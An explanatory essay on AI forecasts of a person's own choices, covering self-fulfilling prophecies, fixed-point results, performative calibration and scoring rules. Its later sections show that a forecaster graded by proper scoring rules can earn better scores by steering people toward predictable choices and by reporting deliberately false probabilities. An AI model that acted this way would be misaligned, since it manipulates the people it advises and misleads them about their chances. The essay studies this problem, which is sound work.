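# AI forecasts of a person's own choices, and how deferring to them changes whether they come true

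## What is peculiar about a forecast of the listener's own choice

An AI system that gives personal advice can also tell someone how likely she is to quit her job or go back to a former partner. Such a forecast differs from most others because the person who hears it also decides whether it comes true. Suppose a student midway through a degree asks an AI system whether she will leave her course. The system has good records, which show that 60% of students with similar grades, attendance and money worries leave if nobody tells them anything about their chances. The obvious answer is 60%, but whether it is correct depends on what she does after hearing it.

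Announcing a 60% chance of rain changes how many people carry umbrellas but does not affect the rain. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew the same contrast with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return. But hearing a forecast of her own choice can change what the student does. She may take the number as a sign that her doubts are sound and start looking for a job, or she may be stung by it and go to see her tutor. In either case, the 60% may no longer describe her, because it describes students who heard no forecast.

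Economists and sociologists worried about this long before AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome being forecast. Twenty years later, Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with a parable in which a sound bank fails in 1932 because a rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He also gave a smaller example, closer to that of the student, in which someone convinced he will fail an examination spends more time worrying than studying, and does badly. A footnote in the same essay names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour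 so that it does not come true. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern with proofs that, under a mild condition, some public forecast can still turn out right. Computer scientists now study predictions that change what they predict under the name *performative prediction*.

Much of this older work is about crowds. A bank run requires many depositors, each watching the others, whereas the student can make the forecast come true on her own. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) surveys both kinds of case. The closest to hers is probably the placebo response, in which a patient's belief that a treatment relieves pain itself eases the pain.

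### Why anyone would ask

People are poor at predicting their own behavior. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews the evidence: people take longer to finish jobs than they expect, are less generous than they predict, and drop plans they fully intended to carry out. Observers tend to predict better, partly because they consider a person's record and what people generally do, while the person herself considers her plans. (Observers can also be too optimistic. The paper's main finding is that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.) So a student who wants to know whether she will leave has a decent reason to ask someone else, and a figure drawn from hundreds of similar students is evidence she would neglect on her own.

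Many people now take personal questions to AI systems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI document in which life advice accounts for 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, counted a narrower category and found a lower share. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6% were from people asking what they specifically should do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those concerned work and career. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

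The way people ask is changing as well. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories, and separated requests for a verdict ("tell me what to think or do") from requests for help in thinking. The share of verdict requests rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. Most participants misjudged their own behaviour, as only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they most often used AI. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited people who already used AI for personal matters. None of these counts separates out requests like the student's, for a forecast of one's own choice, so they don't show how common such requests are.

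### The terms

The *undisclosed forecast* is the probability that a person will do something if she never hears any forecast about it. For the student it is 60%.

The *response function*, usually written f(p), gives the probability that she will make the choice after hearing the forecast p. If the AI tells a thousand students like her that their chance of leaving is 60%, the share who then leave is f(60%). If it tells another thousand that their chance is 90%, the share who leave is f(90%), which may well differ from f(60%). For rain, the function is flat because forecasts don't change the chance of rain.

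*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses two simple shapes for the function. Under "drift", the probability moves some fraction of the way from the undisclosed forecast towards the announced one. If the fraction is a half, hearing 90% moves the student's probability from 60% to 75%. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Real students may follow neither shape, and even good records of students who heard no forecast cannot show which shape is right.

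A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still right after the person has heard it, so that f(p) = p (a fixed point of f). In the drift example, 60% is self-consistent and 90% is not. A *self-fulfilling forecast* only has to make the predicted choice more likely when the person hears it. The 90% forecast is self-fulfilling because it raises her chance of leaving from 60% to 75%, but it is still wrong by fifteen points. (Merton also required the belief to be false at the outset, a condition this wider sense drops.) A *self-defeating forecast* makes the predicted choice less likely when the person hears it.

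A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking whether an AI is calibrated takes forecasts about many students, since any one student either leaves or stays. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as indispensable to a valid probabilistic forecast, but also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, an AI that gave every student the same probability of leaving could be calibrated without being able to tell which students would leave.

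*Deference* means taking the forecaster's probability as one's own belief. The student defers if she hears 60% and then believes there is a 60% chance that she will leave. *Reliance* is broader and means letting advice change what one judges or does, whether or not one believes it.

"Listening to the AI" can mean four different things. The student can believe the forecast, which concerns how likely she thinks she is to leave. She can act on it, which means doing something because of it. She can do what it predicts, which is to leave. Or she can follow advice, which requires a recommendation that a forecast alone does not contain.

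Believing a forecast, relying on it and doing what it predicts can each happen without the others. The student might believe the 60% forecast that she will leave and book an appointment with her tutor because of it. She would then have deferred to the forecast and acted on it, yet she may well end up staying. She might instead think the number is nonsense and leave for unrelated reasons. Or she might dismiss it but find a month later that she has been reading about apprenticeships ever since she heard it, in which case she has relied on it without believing it. So when someone hears a forecast and then does what it predicted, that is poor evidence that she believed it and no evidence that she took it as advice.

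Advice also differs from a forecast in that "You should leave" may be good or bad advice, but it does not become false if she stays. A *conditional forecast* falls between the two. It estimates what would follow if she chose a given option, such as her chance of passing if she stays, and so informs her choice without estimating which option she will choose. One conversation can contain all three, and a student who hears "60% likely to leave" may take it as permission. This overlap also appears in the typology by Cheng and colleagues, where predictions about the future share a heading with verdicts on whether someone is being unreasonable, while requests that the AI make the decision have a separate heading.

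### How deference can undermine a forecast

Deferring to a reliable source is sensible for most forecasts and doesn't make them any worse, but deferring to a forecast of one's own choice can make that forecast worse in four ways.

The forecast can become false because people believe it. Suppose students who hear and believe a 60% forecast of leaving are alarmed, many of them seek help, and only 35% leave. The forecast would have stayed accurate if they had ignored it. This error need not be bad for the students. The economist Ludwig von Mises remarked in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult soothsayers precisely because they want to avoid what the soothsayer foretells.

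A forecast can also become false because people respond to it too strongly. If the 60% forecast persuades undecided students that they will leave, and 85% do, the forecast is wrong even though it pushed people toward the predicted choice. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces a scheme in which a prediction of a direction, or of which side of a threshold something will fall on, becomes more accurate when people tend to fulfil it. For an exact number, the effect on accuracy is uncertain because the response can overshoot. "You will probably leave" is therefore safer for the forecaster than "60%", but it gives the student less information.

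Suppose instead that the forecast comes true, but only because she heeded it. Because of a fault, the AI tells students like her that they have a 90% chance of leaving. They believe it and stop attending lectures, and 90% of them leave. The AI looks perfectly calibrated, but its forecast held no independent information about what these students would have done without it, when only 60% would have left. Merton saw that such an error is hard to correct, since the prophet will point to the course of events as proof that he was right all along.

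Biggs includes that mistake in his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, and people must think it merely reflected how things already stood. His test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. A student who was going to leave whatever anyone told her would still have left, so the forecast was simply a good one. Many of the students who heard 90% would have stayed if they had heard a different forecast. A list of forecasts and outcomes looks the same in both cases. In Perdomo's statistical version of this point, someone who sees only data that a forecaster has helped to produce may conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gives the worry some experimental support, reporting that arbitrary AI predictions became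 more accurate over repeated rounds because participants adapted to them.

Sometimes several different forecasts would each be true if spoken. Imagine that students who hear 30% leave at a rate of 30%, and that those who hear 85% leave at a rate of 85%. Both forecasts are self-consistent. Accuracy alone gives an AI no reason to prefer one to the other, yet the student's future depends heavily on which it picks. At the limit of the drift model, where the probability moves all the way to the announced figure, every number is self-consistent, so accuracy rules out none of them. Biggs calls such beliefs "arbitrary" because a different belief would create a different reality. A forecaster who selects among such forecasts is in effect choosing for the student, who asked only for information, and it is hard to see how a record of accurate forecasts could reveal this.

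Deference can give the forecaster a reason to make people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when predictions influence outcomes, a forecaster can achieve a low error either by learning, which means getting better at predicting people as they currently behave, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They give the example of a video platform that displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch.

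Of every hundred students like this one, 60 leave and 40 stay, so a forecaster who predicts that all of them will leave is wrong 40 times. If hearing "you will almost certainly leave" causes 95 to leave, the same forecaster is wrong only five times, without knowing any more about students. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to steer them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* starts from the demand that experts should not use their predictions to manipulate the world in this way. That demand is hard to meet because steering can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train an AI system on the outcomes of forecasts that people have already heard, and reward it for small errors, the training can favour forecasts that push students into leaving.

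## When a forecast can stay true after it is heard

In the drift example, the undisclosed forecast of 60% happened to stay true after students heard it, because of how we imagined them responding. Suppose that half of all students like ours ignore forecasts about themselves, so 60% of that half leave regardless of the forecast they hear. The other half react to forecasts, but 60% of them also leave if they hear none. We can then vary how the reacting half respond to a forecast p while the undisclosed forecast stays at 60%.

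### Four kinds of listener

Imagine that the reactors are gradual followers, who leave with exactly the probability they hear. The students who ignore the forecast contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the share who leave, and the reactors contribute 0.5 × p, so

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

This is the same as the drift example, and only a 60% forecast stays true after students hear it. That would hold whether a tenth or nine tenths of students reacted, because people who copy a 60% forecast behave like people who never heard it.

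Gradual contrarians instead leave with probability 1 − p, so the response function becomes 0.3 + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.5p. If the AI announces 60%, only 40% of the reactors leave, which brings the total down to 50%. If it then tells the next year's students 50%, 55% leave. Announcing 55% produces 52.5%, and each error is half the size of the one before. The forecasts converge on the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which is about 53%. Here the accurate forecast depends on the share of students who react. It would be about 57% if only a fifth of them reacted and 50% if all of them did.

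Some people may respond only to whether a forecast is above or below 50%. These abrupt followers all leave if it is above 50%, all stay if it is below, and act as if they had heard nothing if it is exactly 50%. As a result, 80% of students leave after any forecast above 50%, and 30% leave after any forecast below it. A forecast of either 80% or 30% therefore comes true if the AI announces it. The undisclosed forecast of 60% would be false if announced, because 80% of students would then leave.

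Abrupt contrarians stay if the AI forecasts that more than 50% of students will leave, and leave if it forecasts less than 50%. If the forecast is above 50%, 30% of the students leave. If it is below 50%, 80% leave, and if it is exactly 50%, 60% leave, so any single number the AI announces to these students will be wrong.

| How the reacting half respond | f(p) | Share who leave after hearing 60% | Self-consistent forecasts |
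|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual followers | 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% | 60% |
| Gradual contrarians | 0.8 − 0.5p | 50% | about 53% |
| Abrupt followers | 0.8 above 50%, 0.3 below | 80% | 30% and 80% |
| Abrupt contrarians | 0.3 above 50%, 0.8 below | 30% | none |

### Why continuity is enough

Abrupt contrarians defeat the forecaster because their response jumps. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon published proofs in 1954 that only a jump can do this. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. It can if the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced number never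 causes more than a tiny change in the outcome.

The argument can be drawn on a square graph, with the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of students who leave on the vertical axis, both running from 0% to 100%. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the outcome, so any point where the response curve meets the diagonal is a self-consistent forecast. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at least once.

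For a choice between two options, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts with more than two outcomes, such as when the student might leave, stay or take a year out.

The curve for abrupt contrarians jumps over the diagonal. It stays level at 80% until the middle of the square, then drops to 30%. Continuity guarantees that a curve meets the diagonal, but it isn't required. The curve for abrupt followers also jumps in the middle, yet it meets the diagonal at 30% and 80%.

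Some jumps in how people respond to a forecast disappear once people differ from one another. Contrarian students are unlikely to all have their breaking point at exactly 50%. If the breaking points are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the share who leave falls in a straight line over that range, and a forecast of about 51.4% is self-consistent. But institutions also create jumps. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold, so two students with nearly the same forecast may get quite different treatment.

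The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the number. Suppose the AI starts at 52% for the contrarians with scattered breaking points, less than a point from the right answer. 50% leave, so it announces 50%, and then 55% leave. It announces 55%, and 42.5% leave. The next results are about 74%, 30% and 80%, and after that the outcome swings between 30% and 80% forever. This method worked for the gradual contrarians because each point of change in the forecast moved the outcome by only half a point, whereas here each point moves it by two and a half. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on data the models have influenced. Under certain conditions on how the developers measure error, retraining settles down if the data are not too sensitive to the model.

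Economists have raised related doubts about the 1954 result. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. So a correct public prediction might exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

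Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging because it includes contrarians. Its "trackers" do what they expect others to do, its "hermits" do the opposite, and both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. This offers some reassurance about traffic forecasts, since drivers try to avoid one another day after day, but it is less useful for the student, who decides once and isn't watching what others do.

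### When several forecasts are true

A continuous response rules out having no true forecast, but there may still be too many. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the announced probability of a run, the actual probability is

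f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so f(p) = p at those values. The newspaper can therefore truthfully report any of the three as the chance of a run.

Small errors affect the three forecasts differently. An announcement of 50% produces a probability of 47.6%, and an announcement of 70% produces 71.8%. If the newspaper kept revising its figure to match its readers' response, any figure below 60% would fall towards 10% and any figure above it would rise towards 90%. Two newspapers that began at 59% and 61% would end up with accurate forecasts for the same bank, one near 10% and the other near 90%.

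Oesterheld and colleagues cite Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees exactly one true forecast if any change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. Both gradual groups of students meet this condition. The bank's depositors do not, since when the forecast is around 60%, each extra point adds about 1.2 points to the chance of a run. The condition roughly means that the forecaster's influence is weak, so an adviser whom people heed closely is most likely to face several true forecasts.

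Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty. They reason that if the gap between p and f(p) could be any size, nobody could draw a useful conclusion from hearing p. They also say that one might want more than self-consistency, and suggest that people could use an AI only for questions with a single, desirable self-consistent answer. The standard does not determine which of several self-consistent forecasts an adviser should choose, or whether a forecaster who wants the best score would announce any of them.

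### Forecasts with a random element

Perdomo does not assume continuity. People may respond to forecasts in any way, with any number of jumps, and an efficient method can still produce forecasts that pass a demanding set of checks. But the forecaster may have to choose numbers partly at random, and the forecasts are right in a weaker sense than f(p) = p for each listener.

Let x stand for what the AI knows about a student, p for the forecast she hears, and y for what she does, with y = 1 if she leaves and y = 0 if she stays. A test c(x, p) gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. Perdomo calls a forecaster *performatively multicalibrated*, to within an error ε and for a given collection of tests, if

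|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the collection.

E means the average over students who have heard their forecasts, so y already includes any effect of hearing p. The difference y − p is how far the forecast fell short, and each test requires these shortfalls to cancel out when weighted in a particular way. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 requires the average forecast to match the share who leave. According to Perdomo, this is the guarantee Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. A test that gives a weight of 1 to students in debt and 0 to the rest requires the same match among students in debt. A test that gives a weight of 1 only when the forecast is 70% requires ordinary calibration at 70%. If the collection contained every possible bounded test, each forecast would have to equal the true probability given everything the AI knows about the student.

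Randomizing the forecast can make it match the abrupt contrarians' behavior on average, which no single number could do. Suppose the AI tells 40% of them, picked at random, that their chance of leaving is just under 50%, and tells the other 60% that it is just over 50%. Of those who hear the lower number, 80% leave, and of those who hear the higher number, 30% leave. The overall share who leave is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, which matches the average forecast.

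This calculation used the response function, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Perdomo does without it by borrowing from *online calibration*, a game between a forecaster and an opponent. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning facts into a forecast. The opponent sees the forecast and then chooses any outcome, even the one that makes the forecaster look worst. Researchers already had algorithms for this game that push the average error on every test towards zero, whatever the opponent does. The opponent could choose the same outcomes as a student who reacts to a forecast, so the same algorithms must work for her.

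The AI therefore runs the algorithm on n students in turn, telling each her forecast and recording what she does. It keeps the n rules it used. For each later student, it draws one of those rules at random and tells her the forecast it gives. Perdomo proves that, with high probability, the error on every test is no larger than the average error in the game plus a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

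For each number it might announce, K29, one of the algorithms he uses, adds up its past shortfalls, giving more weight to cases where the student's circumstances and the forecast were similar. It then announces a number that makes this total zero, if there is one. If the total is positive even at 100%, comparable forecasts have been too low, and it announces 100%. If the total is negative even at 0%, it announces 0%. Otherwise the total is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, and it must pass through zero in between because the measure of similarity is continuous. This is the pencil argument again, but Simon had to assume that voters respond continuously, whereas here the continuity comes from a formula that the forecaster chooses.

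The guarantee is tight only with a lot of data. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound for K29 limits the error to about 12 percentage points after ten thousand students and about one point after a million. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors could be much smaller. Each error is averaged over all students, even when the test concerns a smaller group. If a tenth of students are in debt, an error of one point on the test for that group allows an average gap of ten points between the forecasts they hear and what they do.

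### What calibration promises one listener

Perdomo acknowledges that such a forecaster may achieve very little. In his proof, the forecaster knows nothing about anyone, and people act with almost the probability they hear. If the forecast is 50% or less, they act with a probability one point higher, and if it is more than 50%, one point lower. Every individual forecast is therefore off by a point. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly more. People who hear 50% act slightly more often than forecast, and people who hear the higher number act slightly less often, so the errors cancel and the forecasts are right on average.

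The opposite errors also nearly cancel in any other test that varies continuously with p, because such a test gives nearly the same weight to two nearly equal forecasts. The closer the two forecasts are, the more exactly the errors cancel, so the forecaster can come as close as they like to passing every such test. But about half of the people act and half do not, and the forecasts don't help predict who will act. The average squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. No fixed forecast would have had a larger average squared error than a forecast of 50% for everyone. If the forecaster had told everyone 0%, only 1% would have acted, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

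Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must actively steer people, not just match what they do. That follows if the goal is a small squared error, but that is an odd goal for someone advising a student. If her chances are still close to even after she hears a forecast, a forecast near 50% is accurate.

Perdomo also proves that performatively multicalibrated forecasters are *performatively stable*, at least for yes-or-no outcomes and a suitable set of tests. A forecaster is stable if no rival in the comparison group would have better predicted the outcomes that the forecaster's own forecasts brought about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stability to an echo chamber, because the forecaster never finds a reason in the data to change. A different forecaster might still have been more accurate about the outcomes that its own forecasts would have produced.

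A student who hears 53% from a calibrated AI learns that about 53% of the students who hear that figure leave. She may also learn that the same holds among students in debt or in their second year, if the developers tested for that. She does not learn that her own chance is 53%, because the figure combines students who respond differently to the forecast. In the example of the gradual contrarians and their indifferent classmates, the contrarians leave at a rate of 47% and the indifferent students at 60%. If she knows that she tends to resist being told what she will do, she knows something about her chances that the AI has left out.

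Random forecasts make the gap much wider. If an AI randomly announces numbers just under and just over 50% to contrarian students whose behavior changes abruptly at 50%, its forecasts look perfectly calibrated on any continuous test. Yet 80% of the students who hear the lower number leave. A test that separated the two numbers would expose the error, but such a test is discontinuous at 50%, and Perdomo's formal result does not cover it.

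### The contrarian and the paradox of predictability

Philosophers have long argued about a purer version of the abrupt contrarian, a person who hears a prediction with no probability attached and always does the opposite. Donald MacKay raised one version of the problem in 1960 and Michael Scriven another in 1965. Philosophers now call it the *paradox of predictability*.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem in algebra. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor must make P = A. If the person hears P and always defies it, then A = not-P, so the predictor must solve P = not-P, which has no solution. Better information doesn't help. If the predictor announces 0 whenever it cannot find an answer, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the person will do 1, but announcing 1 would make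 her do 0. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a fatalist who does whatever she hears predicted. The equation is then P = P, so every prediction succeeds.

The impossibility depends on the predictor having to give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose instead that the predictor can give a probability p, and the contrarian responds by degrees, acting with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50% then stays true after the contrarian hears it, as the 1954 theorem requires, though it is not very informative.

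Scriven wanted a stronger conclusion, that some human choices are unpredictable in principle even if nobody announces a prediction. His contrarian has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation in private, and does the opposite of the result. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that the argument needs both parties to finish their calculations. But each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Without that assumption, his argument shows only that every predictor could meet a contrarian too quick for him, and a quicker predictor might still predict what that contrarian does.

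They also answer the suggestion that the predictor should work out a prediction and then reverse it. However many times he reverses it, he must settle on a final prediction, which the contrarian copies and acts against. Their objection to Scriven does not apply when the predictor announces the prediction, because the contrarian then has nothing to calculate. They accept that she will do something else in that case.

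According to the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2011), MacKay had concluded instead that a person is free if no prediction of her decision has an unconditional claim on her assent. A prediction has such a claim if she would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. An onlooker may be bound to accept a prediction of her decision even though she is not. Rummens and Cuypers object that this view rests on an implausible idea of truth, in which a prediction is true only if it would hold regardless of whether she heard it or believed it.

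The objection seems right about truth, but MacKay's condition is still a useful check on a forecast, and it is stricter than self-consistency. Among the abrupt followers, a forecast that 80% will leave is self-consistent, but if all the students who heard it ignored it, 60% would leave, and they would have been right to disbelieve it. Among the gradual followers, a forecast of 60% meets MacKay's condition because it holds both for students who accept it and for those who ignore it.

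Much of the recent debate is about physics. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the universe's complete state at one moment fix everything that happens later, so a sufficiently well-informed being should be able to predict even a contrarian. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, answers that nothing inside the universe could have enough information about its total state to make such a prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, compares the puzzle with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He thinks the best explanation is that laws of nature are summaries of the universe's whole history, including what the contrarian has yet to do. Takács goes further, arguing that the paradox shows scientific determinism is self-contradictory.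 That is hard to reconcile with Rummens and Cuypers' point that an observer outside the universe, whose prediction changes nothing in it, could use the same laws to infer both the failed prediction and the action that defeats it.

An AI adviser can stay neutral in this dispute, since nobody in it thinks a flat prediction can stay true once it is announced to someone who reliably defies it. Ismael points out that a predictor may get the contrarian right if the prediction stays hidden, but must get her wrong, with the same evidence, if she hears it, because the announcement is then one of the causes of what she does. So an AI might be able to write down what the student will do and keep it sealed, yet have nothing both definite and true to tell her beforehand.

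None of this shows that the contrarian has free will. Rummens and Cuypers note that one could program a computer to output 1 when it receives the prediction 0, and 0 when it receives the prediction 1. Ismael describes a box that flashes green when given the prediction "red". Such devices are as impossible to predict as any human being when they are told the prediction, and no one supposes that they are free.

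Being predictable doesn't show that a person lacks freedom, either. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, meaning they can go along with a prediction or reject it, for instance if they find that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Rummens and Cuypers think such control could exist in a deterministic universe. In their example, a man hears that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, sees no good reason not to, and helps. It would be odd to call him less free because someone predicted it.

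## What a forecaster is rewarded for saying

When half the students are gradual followers and the other half ignore forecasts, the only self-consistent forecast is 60%. An AI that knew how the students respond could announce that figure. Whether doing so would earn it the best score depends on how its developers grade its forecasts.

A common way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If p is the forecast probability that a student will leave, and y is 1 if she leaves and 0 if she stays, the forecaster's loss is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 60% gives a loss of 0.16 if she leaves and 0.36 if she stays.

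Suppose that she never hears the forecast and that her true chance of leaving is q. The average loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable she is. It is 0.25 for a student whose chance is 50%, and 0.09 for one whose chance is 10% or 90%. The forecaster cannot change q, so the only way to lower the loss is to bring p closer to q. If q is 60%, announcing 60% gives an average loss of 0.24, announcing 70% gives 0.25, and announcing 100% gives 0.40.

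This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. It is strictly proper because every report except the true probability does worse. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy made a limitation of the theory explicit in 1956 by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

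### When the forecast moves the student

If the student hears the forecast, her chance of leaving is f(p), and the average loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Now both terms depend on p, so steering the student towards a more predictable choice can pay even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

Gradual followers leave with the probability they hear. If half the students are gradual followers and half ignore the forecast, the overall probability of leaving is f(p) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5p = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the forecast's expected squared error simplifies to 0.30 − 0.10p. This error falls as p rises, so a higher forecast earns a better score.

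| Forecast announced | Share who leave | Squared error | Variance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring report is 100%. It is wrong by twenty points, since 80% of students leave, and it causes twenty more students in every hundred to leave. The forecaster is not rewarded for departures themselves. If the undisclosed forecast were 40%, the best-scoring report would be 0%, and only 20% would leave.

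The incentive to distort the forecast is weaker when fewer students react. If a quarter of students are gradual followers and the rest ignore the forecast, f(p) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25p = 0.45 + 0.25p, and 60% is still the only self-consistent forecast. The best-scoring report is 65%, after which about 61% leave, but reporting 65% instead of 60% lowers the loss only from 0.24 to 0.23875. If half the students are gradual contrarians instead, the best-scoring report is too low rather than too high. It is 52.5%, slightly below the 53.75% who then leave, because a few more contrarians leave when the forecast is lower.

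A little calculus gives the general pattern. At any best-scoring report between 0% and 100%,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how many points the outcome moves for each point of forecast. In the milder example the slope is 0.25 and the report is 15 points above 50%, so the error is 3.75 points. If the response function is a straight line with a slope above one half, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

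A scoring rule can also favor one true forecast over another. If half the students are abrupt followers, forecasts of 30% and 80% both come true, with losses of 0.21 and 0.16. A forecaster who wants the best score would choose 80%, and fifty more students in every hundred would leave than with a forecast of 30%. In the bank example, the true forecasts of 10% and 90% tie at 0.09. But a newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run was certain, which would raise the chance of a run to 94.6% and lower the newspaper's loss to 0.054.

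### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, one can construct a response function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast, yet another forecast scores better.

Their proof starts with people who do exactly what they hear, so that every forecast is true. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score of a true forecast is a bowl-shaped function of the probability. So for any chosen forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some other true forecast has a higher expected score. If people's response is then weakened very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast remains true, the expected scores change too little to close the gap. The other forecast still scores higher, although it is now false.

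Such cases are common. If someone draws the response function at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring report is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. For the Brier score, this follows from the formula above. The error disappears only if the report is exactly 50% or the slope at that point is zero, and a random function has zero probability of meeting either condition.

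A forecast that is almost never exactly right may still be close. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most the slope of the response function times a ratio. The numerator measures how fast a truthful forecaster's score improves as the event becomes more certain, which is the reward for steering. The denominator measures how sharply the scoring rule penalizes a misstatement. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the ratio is the distance of the report from 50%, so a slope of 0.25 allows an error of at most 12.5 points. Among upward-sloping straight lines, a slope of one half allows the largest error. A student whose self-consistent forecast was 51% would then be told 100%, and her real chance would rise to about 75%.

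With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can keep this error as small as one likes by increasing the penalty for misreporting exponentially with the probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is one half, the rule must penalize a small mistake near 67% about four thousand times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has penalties this uneven, and they warn that an AI trained on one might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small.

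Even that workaround fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as the student leaving, staying or taking a year out. No proper scoring rule can then reduce the worst error below a certain minimum. As long as forecasts have only a little influence, this minimum grows at least in proportion to that influence.

To estimate typical errors, they also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, using 1,000 random linear response functions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.100, and in a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. This distance combines all five probabilities, so it does not translate directly into percentage points. The errors were usually far smaller than the theoretical limits. The location of the self-consistent forecast affected them more than the strength of the forecaster's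 influence did.

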